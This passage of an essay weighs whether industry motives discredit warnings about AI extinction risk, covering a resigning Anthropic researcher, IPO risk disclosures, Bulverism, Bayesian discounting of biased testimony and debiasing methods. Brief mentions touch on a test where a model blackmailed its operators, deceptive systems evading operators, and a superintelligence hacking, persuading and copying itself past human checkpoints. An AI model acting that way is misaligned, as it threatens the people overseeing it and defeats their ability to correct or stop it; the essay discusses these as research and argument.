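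He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if frightening people made AI companies more valuable and lose money if it made them less valuable. He also gained attention, as his announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. Two of the rewards on Ng's list, money and attention, therefore conflicted, at least where Anthropic was concerned.

If he wanted attention, he was oddly restrained, since alleging a scandal would have made a better story. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, he also found the company's safety efforts sincere.

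Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes another claim from the researcher's announcement, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If this is true, some people in the industry are insincere, but in a way that makes the risk sound smaller. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim.

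Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then wrote that Coxon was correct. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. A company presenting itself as the saviour would presumably prefer him to say that it did have a plan.

### An industry product or a distraction?

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, interprets the episode as marketing. He has long called such warnings the "human extinction humble brag", in which a company seeks money by saying its technology is so good that it could wipe everyone out. He argues that if the companies disliked what Coxon said, they would have tried to silence him or argue back, but instead they doubled down. He also thinks competition traps them into making these claims, because if Sam Altman says that OpenAI's models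 could end humanity and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't say the same of his, people will assume that OpenAI's are better.

Anthropic's failure to contradict Coxon is weak evidence, because a company known for caution would have looked terrible if it had attacked an employee for worrying. Hamiel also weakens his own case by mentioning that Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute. The institute is known for predicting extinction, so Hubinger's worry probably didn't begin with a wish to promote Anthropic. His old colleagues' influence seems a more plausible explanation than his employer's financial interests.

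Ball suspects that the industry has deceived itself into believing its own myth. Coxon's lost shares don't count against this, because people make sacrifices for myths they believe. Ball also notes that the warnings are old. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom had an AI model to sell. He thinks the industry exploited long-standing stories about intelligent machines. This is a more careful claim than the one in the article's subheading, that the industry imposed the story.

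Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks guessing what the executives believe is a waste of time. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harm that AI already does. This claim is mainly about the effect of the warnings, and it could be true even if all of them were sincere. But she returns to motive when she calls the timing suspicious, because the warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

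The effect of warnings about existential risk is easier to study than the motives behind them. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Lennard could reply that the important question is how legislators spend their time, which these experiments did not measure.

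### Did the warnings bring in money?

If warnings attract investors, share prices should tend to rise after a dramatic one. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. On 14 September, the next trading day, an index of American chip companies fell 6% and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety.

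Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still rose that day, perhaps because the companies could profit from spending less on chips. (The Straits Times reports that Meta fell, but its figures seem to be from early trading.) The executives had called for a slowdown as well as describing a danger, so investors may have been responding to the prospect of fewer chip orders. The fall counts against the idea that such statements reliably raise money, but we can't tell from it what investors think of the danger itself.

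Anthropic's sale of shares is a closer test of whether a company gains from playing up the risk. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) describes a leaked draft of the company's prospectus, in which 80 of 261 pages were about risks. Anthropic wanted a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its previous one. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, said that ordinary investors had "every reason to question" whether a company whose models misbehave can keep growing.

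Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That is 28%, compared with about 15% for SpaceX. But American companies must disclose such risks, and investors can sue a company that leaves out something important, so lawyers would want those pages even if nobody at the company was worried.

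The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic were using fear to sell itself, one would most expect to see it in this filing, which is addressed to investors.

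Fear of AI could raise the price of AI shares without anyone having planned it, if the investor Paul Kedrosky is right. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes him comparing the mood of investors buying the shares to "the last plane out of Saigon". He was partly joking, but in his account they are nervous about what AI will do to their jobs and security, and want to make some money from it first.

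### Those who left, those who stayed and those who came first

Each motive leads one to expect something different when people change jobs, or when money arrives.

| If this drives people's views | People who leave a company should | People who stay should | People who worried before there was money should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting the company | Warn less | Warn the most | Be rare |
| Salary and shares | Worry more | Be calm | Calm down once they are paid |
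| Attention | Warn while anyone listens | Warn if their employer allows it | Get louder as their audience grows |
| Pride in one's work | Stay calm | Stay calm | Calm down once they have built something |

In the first column, promoting the company is a poor explanation for the warnings. Coxon warned more loudly as he left, and NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton has warned repeatedly since leaving Google in 2023. Pride is a poor explanation too, at least for Hinton, who did as much as anyone to create the technology. The salary motive fits both men fairly well. But if 1,000 people work for a company and the three most frightened resign in protest, those three end up on television. Someone who leaves for a better-paid job and isn't worried about extinction has no reason to announce it.

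The sceptics are hard to test in the same way. Yann LeCun remained a sceptic after leaving Meta. This would count against the salary motive if he had left the industry, but he founded an AI company.

Among those who stayed, Hubinger is hard to explain by the salary motive, since probably few people with a stake in Anthropic have said anything more alarming about AI. But his salary may influence a different belief. A person who puts the risk above 10% can stay in good conscience only if they think their work reduces it. They might put the chance of extinction at 12% if Anthropic stays in the race and 15% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals, in which case Anthropic reduces the risk by three percentage points. But if its presence makes everyone else hurry, the chance without it might be only 10%, and Anthropic adds two points. Both views put the risk at 12% with Anthropic in the race,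 but a person with shares has a reason to prefer the first.

That kind of reasoning is common in the industry. Stanciuc describes researchers who see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would otherwise get there first. Coxon told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he wasn't convinced it should continue just because China might win. The filing, as thezvi summarises it, goes further and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, the development Coxon fears most.

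Money can't explain why the first people worried. Altman, like Bostrom and Hawking, was worried early. In early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. PauseAI is right that the worry didn't begin as advertising, but its claim that AI companies said almost nothing about the risk until May 2023 goes too far, given what Altman had written. Money may still have affected which of the early worriers became famous. Those who concluded that they should build AI themselves, carefully, had much more to offer investors than those who concluded that nobody should build it, and they could raise billions.

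### An explanation that works both ways

Nearly all these explanations could easily be adapted to fit the opposite statement. A company that warns of extinction can be said to want to look powerful, and one that says its products are safe can be said to want to avoid regulation and protect its reputation. If an explanation fits either statement equally well, the statement the company actually made is no evidence for it (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1). Little in these explanations is specific to AI either, since a critic could say the same about nuclear power or climate change.

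PauseAI's account of its critics has the same defect. PauseAI says that critics call people worried about AI risk a cult or a tool of big tech because those ideas are more comforting than the truth. Under that explanation, any criticism counts as a symptom of fear, even if it is correct.

Motives may still have influence. A company may well gain from alarming legislators and reassuring customers in the same week. But a critic who claims this has to say which audience will hear which message, and could turn out to be wrong. The charge that oil companies played down climate change became convincing because it could be checked in a similar way. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared Exxon's internal research with its public statements, and showed that its scientists had predicted global warming accurately for decades while the company cast doubt on such predictions. Internal messages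 from AI companies could also show whether their leaders are more frightened in private than in public, as Coxon says, or less, as someone who accuses them of lying should expect.

Researchers would need a different test for self-deception, because it leaves no gap between private and public statements. They would have to compare people who have the same evidence but different stakes, as Kunda did with men and women who drank a lot of coffee. Two engineers who joined Anthropic a few months apart, just before and just after its valuation jumped, may do the same work and read the same papers, while one owns several times as many shares. Researchers could ask a few hundred such people for their p(doom) anonymously, and also collect what they have said in public. If owning shares makes people less worried, those who own more should give lower estimates even in private. If the warnings are marketing,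 those who own more should sound more worried in public than they do in private. And if self-interest has led people to believe their own marketing, those who own more should be more worried than those who own less, both in public and in private.

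## Does explaining a belief show that it is false?

If researchers found that engineers who own more shares in an AI company give lower estimates of extinction risk, they still wouldn't know whose estimates were most accurate.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, complained in the 1940s that people often explain why their opponents hold a belief without first showing that it is false. He called this habit Bulverism, after a character he invented named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so foolish.

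C. S. Lewis compared testing a belief to checking a bank balance. If a man adds up his accounts and concludes that he is rich, a friend may suspect wishful thinking. Studying his character won't tell her how much he has in the bank, so she has to check his figures. If she finds a mistake, his wishes may then explain why he made it.

Everyone's beliefs have causes, and some causes are good reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory caused the belief and is also good evidence for it, so you wouldn't be embarrassed if someone pointed it out. Finding the cause of a belief therefore doesn't establish what Lewis said the Bulverist tries to show, that "the other man has causes and not reasons" (quoted in a reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words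 C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

### When is it fair to mention the person?

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief false because of its origin. August Kekulé said that benzene's ring shape came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists who rejected the idea because it came from a daydream would have been wrong, since benzene is a ring. The fallacy overlooks the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people discover an idea and how they justify it, which *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses.

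An ad hominem argument criticises a person's character or circumstances instead of trying to disprove what they argue, according to Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*. It would be ad hominem to say that Andrew Ng must be wrong about open models because he runs a company that teaches people to build AI.

Textbooks usually call all such attacks fallacies, but some philosophers disagree. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* denies that a distinct ad hominem fallacy exists. According to Scientific American, Douglas Walton thinks that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue. Aberdein defends them when they point out a vice in how someone argues. For instance, if a writer has misquoted three opponents, it is sensible to tell readers before they rely on the fourth quotation.

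Neither label fits when the evidence is a person's testimony. Outsiders can't check Jacob Coxon's claim that senior people in the industry hide their fears, so they have to judge whether he is honest and was in a position to know.

It is also not a fallacy to notice that someone's only reason for a belief is worthless. If you think it is three o'clock because of the kitchen clock, and then learn that the clock stopped last week, you should no longer be confident that it is three, although it might be.

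### The missing premise

A debunking explanation is an account of why someone holds a belief that is offered as a reason to doubt it. In conversation it often goes like this:

1. Ellen thinks that AI will cause an existential catastrophe because her friends think so.
2. Therefore, it probably won't.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A better version adds a premise and concludes less:

1. Ellen thinks that AI will cause an existential catastrophe because her friends think so.
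2. Her friends would have led her to think so whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, Ellen's belief is no evidence that it is true.

Critics rarely defend the second premise, although the argument fails without it. Ellen's friends may have read the research carefully, and might have reached the opposite view if its results had been different. Her belief would then depend on the facts through her friends' beliefs, just as a cardiologist's belief about smoking can depend on the facts through colleagues she trusts.

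Even with the extra premise, the argument gives no reason to think that AI is safe. If a weather forecaster admits that she predicted rain because a coin landed heads, you have reason to go back to whatever you would have expected without her forecast, but not to expect sunshine.

What Ellen herself should do depends on what other grounds she has for her belief. In one of White's cases, you are convinced that Smith is a murderer, and then learn that your beliefs about him are a strange effect of a coma. You never had any good reason to suspect him, so you should stop believing he is a murderer. Ellen isn't in that position if she has also read arguments about AI. White distinguishes cases like the coma from those in which a person says "I only believe this because of how I was brought up" and then reexamines the question. If she then changes her mind, it may be because of what she found,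 not because of the explanation.

The case is harder if Ellen has good evidence but something may have distorted how she weighs it. She might learn, for example, that a coin toss in her head decided whether the evidence would seem to her to support danger or safety. White and other philosophers have argued that she need not give up her conclusion if she did in fact weigh the evidence correctly. Katia Vavova disagrees in her 2018 paper *Irrelevant Influences*. She argues that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think they are mistaken.

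Under Vavova's condition, Ellen needs to change her mind only if she has a positive reason to think she is mistaken. She doesn't have to prove from scratch that she is reliable, which nobody could do. G. A. Cohen had such a reason, because he knew that equally able students at Oxford and Harvard came to hold opposite views, so at least one of the two departments was leading its students to a false view. An engineer might learn that she would have had a different opinion of AI if she had studied medieval history, but that gives her no such reason, since she would also have known much less about AI.

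Joshi's *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* gives a more general reason to doubt a belief when being wrong does the believer almost no harm, other people judge the believer for holding it, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. Kahan and colleagues expected identity-protective cognition under much the same conditions, and such cognition would make the missing premise more plausible. Many opinions about extinction from AI fit this description, including opinions that the risk is negligible. The description fits less well for someone who has changed careers or given up shares over the question, because that person has more to lose by being wrong.

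### What is a biased warning worth?

Bayes' rule can show how much a motive takes away from someone's word. Start with a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. A researcher who has worked on the system then warns that it is. If she is four times as likely to give this warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the new odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}, \quad \text{or about } 31\%$$

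Now let the warning come from a consultant who sells protection against dangerous AI. He would give it with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} = \frac{1}{8}, \quad \text{or about } 11\%$$

His motive makes his warning very weak evidence, so the estimate rises only slightly from 10%. It shouldn't fall below that, because he is still slightly more likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one. His warning would be evidence against the danger only if he were more likely to warn when there was none, and few motives have that effect.

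We would learn more from his silence than from his warning. He keeps quiet 10% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't, so his silence should lower the estimate to about 5%.

The same calculation works for reassurance. If a chief executive would call the system safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 95% of the time if it were dangerous, that reassurance should lower the estimated probability of danger only from 10% to 9.6%. People who speak against their own interest deserve more attention. If an employee with shares in the company would give a warning 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it were not, her warning should raise the same 10% estimate to 53%.

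These probabilities are invented, and anyone who wants to dismiss a speaker can choose numbers that support doing so. But writing them down makes it easier to notice when a critic assumes that consultants would say anything for money and chief executives wouldn't.

An argument differs from a warning in that a listener may be able to check it. If the consultant gives a mathematician a proof, and she checks every step and finds no mistake, she no longer needs to trust him, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on his honesty.

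Still, a speaker's motives can matter when he chooses what evidence to show a listener. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a juror who knows a lawyer will find experts to support the lawyer's side. The juror can sometimes discount these experts even with no reason to think any of them is biased.

AI companies can select test results in the same way. Say that a dangerous system passes a safety test half the time and a safe one passes 90% of the time. A single pass should lower the 10% estimate to about 6%. But if the company ran five independent tests and would publish any pass while hiding the failures, a dangerous system had a 97% chance of giving it something to publish:

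$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

A safe system was almost certain to do so. The published pass should therefore lower the estimate only to about 9.7%, even though the company's report is entirely true. A safety researcher who runs hundreds of trials and publishes only the alarming ones misleads readers into overestimating the risk.

An author's motives matter for long arguments too, because nobody checks such arguments completely. If each step of a 20-step argument has a 1% chance of hiding a mistake that readers would miss, there is an 82% chance that every step is sound. If the author wanted the conclusion badly enough to check less carefully, and the chance of a hidden mistake rises to 3% per step, the chance that every step is sound falls to 54%. Arguments about extinction are often long, so readers have good reason to care how hard their authors looked for mistakes.

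### How do we know that someone is biased?

The calculations above assume that the speaker is biased. Ballantyne asks what would justify that assumption and examines several ways of arguing that an opponent is biased.

The most tempting way to argue that an opponent is biased is what Ballantyne calls dogmatic dismissal, which starts from one's own view. If I'm right about AI, my opponent is wrong, and since she is intelligent and knows the evidence, bias must explain her mistake. This reasoning would let anyone reject every opponent, including people who know far more, without ever having to change their mind.

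It is also reasonable to suspect that something other than the evidence is affecting someone's belief if they have ignored overwhelming evidence. Some members of the Flat Earth Society, for example, are clever and have seen the photographs of the Earth from space. But most disagreements aren't like this. On extinction from AI, neither the concerned nor the sceptics have evidence as strong as those photographs.

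A better way to discount an opinion is to identify something that usually biases people. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a music contest. The man next to you disagrees, and you then find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is right, because you know that fathers tend to favor their own children.

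Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouritism, his training may cancel the effect of being a father. So we can conclude that he is biased only if we also know of nothing that counteracts the bias. A critic who says that an AI researcher's salary biases her should look for signs that something counteracts it, such as whether she has published results that embarrassed her employer.

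Ballantyne also stresses that a biased person is at some risk of error but may still be right. For example, Aksel may really have played better, and his father may have noticed. Ballantyne concludes that people often lack good grounds for calling their opponents biased, and so may have considerable reason to be less confident in their own views.

### Cegłowski's talk

In October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk that uses both kinds of criticism more openly than most, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He mainly criticizes Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine as intelligent as a person could quickly improve itself until nobody could control it.

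Cegłowski separates what he calls the inside view from the outside view. In his example, people in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You take the inside view if you question them about the UFO. You take the outside view if you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and close the door however good their answers were. He then gives 11 objections to the argument about AI, and then ten to the people who believe it and the culture they have created.

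| His heading | His objection | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking's Cat | Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, so greater intelligence may not bring control | AI |
| Slavic Pessimism | People can't build a secure webcam, so they won't build a superintelligence with safe values | AI |
| Brain Surgery | An AI may have no separate part that it can improve again and again | AI |
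| Religion 2.0 | The belief gives atheists a God, a Devil and a hope of immortality | Believers |
| Incentivizing Crazy | More outlandish ideas win more credit among enthusiasts | Believers |
| String Theory For Programmers | AI risk is beyond the reach of experiment, and appeals to people who trust long chains of reasoning | Both |

Objections to the idea that AI poses an existential risk can be right or wrong whatever anyone's motives are. One objection is that a less intelligent species can sometimes hold out against a more intelligent one, as emus did in the 1930s when Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat them. People who are concerned about AI can reply that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, and both sides can then discuss which comparison is closer to the case of AI.

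The webcam objection is a strange one for a sceptic to make. If nobody can build anything securely, safety research may well fail, but the machine is no less dangerous. Yampolskiy uses almost the same premise to argue that the risk is very high.

Some objections are also out of date. Cegłowski said that the AI of 2016 had nothing in it that could be improved repeatedly, except by retraining it on more data. AI companies now openly try to get AI to improve AI, though that doesn't show that the process will accelerate out of control, as Bostrom feared. Cegłowski also expected an AI to stay on a server and rely on persuading people to do things, but companies now give their systems tools to act on other computers.

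The religious comparison has a different weakness. Cegłowski counts four ways a superintelligence might make people immortal and asks what other belief system offers so many. This is a good reason to suspect wishful thinking in people who expect to live forever, but it does much less to explain why someone would expect to die within ten years.

His best case for the outside view comes from his own experience. As a young man he used to drive home through the forest at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to take him. He realised that he was easy to persuade. If bad arguments convince someone nearly as often as good ones, his being convinced by an argument is worth about as much as the consultant's warning. This is a sound reason for such a person to stay near his prior. He still has to decide what the prior should be, and he will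 get very different answers if he compares people concerned about AI with a UFO cult or with scientists worried about their own inventions.

One online reply called part of the talk Bulverism. It quoted Cegłowski's remark that a computer taking over the world is a staple of science fiction, and said he was attacking the supposed source of the idea instead of its content. That seems unfair to the talk as a whole, because he argues against the idea before explaining why people believe it, as Lewis asked. But he also says there is something unpleasant about the alarm "even if you find [the arguments for it] persuasive". His psychological objections are therefore meant to work even on people who reject all his others, and the charge of Bulverism fits that use of them.

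The same reply suggested a useful test, which is whether Cegłowski would have given this talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare an answer. It also pointed out that the talk begins with physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They did the calculation, rather than asking what sort of person worries about that, and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

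The talk still circulates, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it to new readers in June 2026. The article mentions Hawking's cat and the doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, but its headline comes from the talk's psychological half.

### Three arguments without their authors

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take the opposite approach. They collect sceptics' objections from newspapers, interviews and blogs, rewrite the three they think are most common as numbered premises and conclusions, and assess each one. They say it matters little who made an argument, or whether any one person would accept every step of their version.

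Lennard makes the first argument, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. It supposedly does this by bringing in investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning companies and politicians towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little support. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of the investment boom, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They grant that talk of extinction may distract people somewhat. Even if it distracted them a great deal, extinction could still be likely, since the argument is about the effects of a belief, not its truth.

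The second argument is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness or greed, so people should work on those failings instead of studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several teams might each act responsibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender can say that failing to foresee this is a human failing. But they argue that if every possible disaster counts as the result of a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is no use until someone works out which ones matter, and that may require studying takeovers.

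The third argument is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints where they could have stopped. They would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy, let it near dangerous weapons and then fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would offer no protection, because a superintelligence could hack, persuade people and copy itself. They have more hope for the first checkpoint, the decision to build it, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree not to build it. No leading company joined the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

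They assume a great deal in their answer on the later checkpoints. They start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and infer that it could get round almost any obstacle. Someone like Barnett, who expects AI systems to be powerful but manageable for a long time, won't accept that the dangerous system arrives before people have learned to control weaker ones. The calls in September 2026 for a slowdown are also at least some evidence that companies may be more willing to stop than they were in 2023.

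One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause. A Bulverist would dismiss the paper for that reason alone. But the premises are numbered, so a suspicious reader can look for a step where a wish for a pause might have caused a mistake, and can say exactly what is wrong with it. Uuk's job is a better reason to ask how the arguments were chosen than to dismiss the paper. The paper assesses three arguments from the popular press, and a sceptic might think that the strongest ones are elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that there are others.

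### The bias blind spot

People who explain their opponents' beliefs seldom explain their own in the same way. In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the bias blind spot. They described several common biases to Stanford students, who on average considered themselves less prone to these biases than other Americans and even than their classmates. Travellers at an airport also considered themselves less prone to them than other travellers.

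In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than their peers then read about this tendency. Most still insisted their ratings were accurate, and some said they had been too modest.

Pronin's explanation is that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. An engineer who wonders whether her salary has affected her opinion examines her own thoughts, finds only arguments, and concludes that it hasn't. She can't examine a colleague's thoughts, so she looks at his salary instead. But bias mostly works without anyone noticing it, so finding no sign of it in her own thoughts is little evidence that she is unbiased.

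Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to think of oneself as less biased than others. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

Debunking is hard to do fairly. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who suspects that biases lead some of his colleagues to believe what they want to, and who thinks he has more self-knowledge than they do. He may be right, but most people would say the same of themselves. *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position to hold firm against disagreement than a biased one. That seems true, but a biased person will usually feel they are in the stronger position too. Mugg and Khalidi, in *The bias paradox*, raise the deeper problem that people can use only their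 own reasoning to judge whether they reason well.

Accusations of bias also affect the people who hear them. In experiments reported in 2008, Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that participants saw people who disagreed with them as biased, and that the more biased they thought an opponent was, the more they favoured confrontation over cooperation. Participants who were prompted to see an opponent as biased became more confrontational. Other people then saw the confrontational participants as biased and less deserving of cooperation.

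Kennedy and Pronin describe this as a spiral. In the dispute over AI, for example, a sceptic might decide that the people who are concerned belong to a cult and stop answering their arguments. They might then take his silence as a sign that he is protecting his shares. Each side would then have better evidence than before that the other isn't listening.

### Should motives be off limits?

One might conclude from all this that polite people should never mention motives. But such a rule would distort the discussion in other ways.

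If people were not allowed to discuss motives, they would still think about them. Suppose a reader distrusts a company's safety report because the company profits from it, but she may criticise only its methods. She will tend to exaggerate small faults in the methods, and the company will answer her criticism without understanding why she is still unconvinced. If she had stated her real objection, the company could have offered to let outsiders repeat the tests.

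The rule would also favour whoever can afford to produce the most arguments. A large company can pay 50 people to write reassuring papers, and a critic who has to answer each one on its merits could not keep up.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles from an earlier dispute, over whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it wasn't, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. A reader with one evening and no medical training would have done well to ignore the arguments and check who funded each article.

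Barnes and Bero compared many articles with and without the suspected cause, and researchers could establish the harm independently by studying who got ill. Speculation about a single person's motives has neither advantage. A similar comparison is possible for AI, and the podcast study made a start by comparing guests from industry with academics. But there is no similar independent check on the risk of extinction. If authors from AI companies were far less worried than everyone else, readers would know that the two groups differ, but not which of them to discount.

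### Checks to run on oneself

If people can't see their own biases by looking inward, they need other methods. Psychologists have tested several, with mixed results.

The best-supported remedy for biased reasoning is to consider the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one with evidence for each side. Telling some participants to be as fair and objective as possible made no difference. They still thought the study that supported their view was better done, and their views moved further apart. The researchers told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and their bias largely disappeared.

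Readers of AI research can check whether a study's result is affecting how they judge its method. If a study reports that a model blackmailed its operators in a test, a reader who objects that the set-up was artificial can ask whether she would have objected if the model had refused. A reader who found the study convincing can ask whether a refusal in the same set-up would have reassured him at all.

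The method has also worked with experts. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a used car to German mechanics and dealers and mentioned a price that was either too high or too low. The experts' valuations moved towards that price, but much less if they had first thought of reasons why it might be wrong.

Trying to think of too many alternatives can backfire, and two or three are probably enough. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to think of ten found it difficult, and became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. A sceptic who struggles to list ten ways in which AI could kill everyone may likewise take the difficulty as a sign that it can't.

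Another check is to summarize an opponent's case so well that the opponent accepts the summary. The journalist Tom Chivers tried to do this in his 2019 book about the rationalists, and Aaronson (2019), in *Book Review*, praises him for being able to repeat complicated arguments correctly before he attacks them. Aaronson also predicts that this will make readers suspect Chivers of secretly being a rationalist.

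There is less evidence that summarising an opponent's case changes the speaker's own mind. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides could summarise each other's arguments fairly well but hardly changed their minds. In 2019, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker found that people who had to think of arguments for the other side were less persuaded by them if they first imagined an opponent's point of view. They then tended to think of arguments that appealed to the opponent's values and clashed with their own. So it may be better to separate summarising an opponent's case from testing one's own opinion. An accurate summary keeps a person from attacking something nobody believes, while a test of her own opinion requires the version of the case that she would find hardest to dismiss.

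A third method is to ask people to explain step by step how a policy they favour would work. When Philip Fernbach and colleagues tried this in 2013, many people found that they couldn't, and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times. People did realise that they understood less than they had thought, but their opinions didn't become more moderate. The method may still be worth using to find out what people don't know, for example by asking a confident sceptic exactly how operators would notice and stop a deceptive system, or a confident pessimist how the system would get past them.

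Learning that introspection is unreliable can reduce the blind spot. Pronin and Matthew Kugler had some students read an article about how much thinking is unconscious, and those students no longer claimed to be less biased than their peers. It is less clear whether such lessons last. In *Critical Thinking and Cognitive Bias*, Maynes (2015) argues that students need to practice monitoring their own thinking until it becomes a habit.

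People can also judge themselves as they would judge a stranger. Before a charity sold daffodils at Cornell University, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy one. 83% said they would, but the students expected only 56% of others to do so. 43% did, so their estimate for other students was much closer to how they themselves behaved. An engineer at an AI company could do the same by writing down her job, her shares and what her friends believe, then asking what she would expect a stranger in that position to think about extinction. If the answer matches her own view, she has good reason to check her figures.
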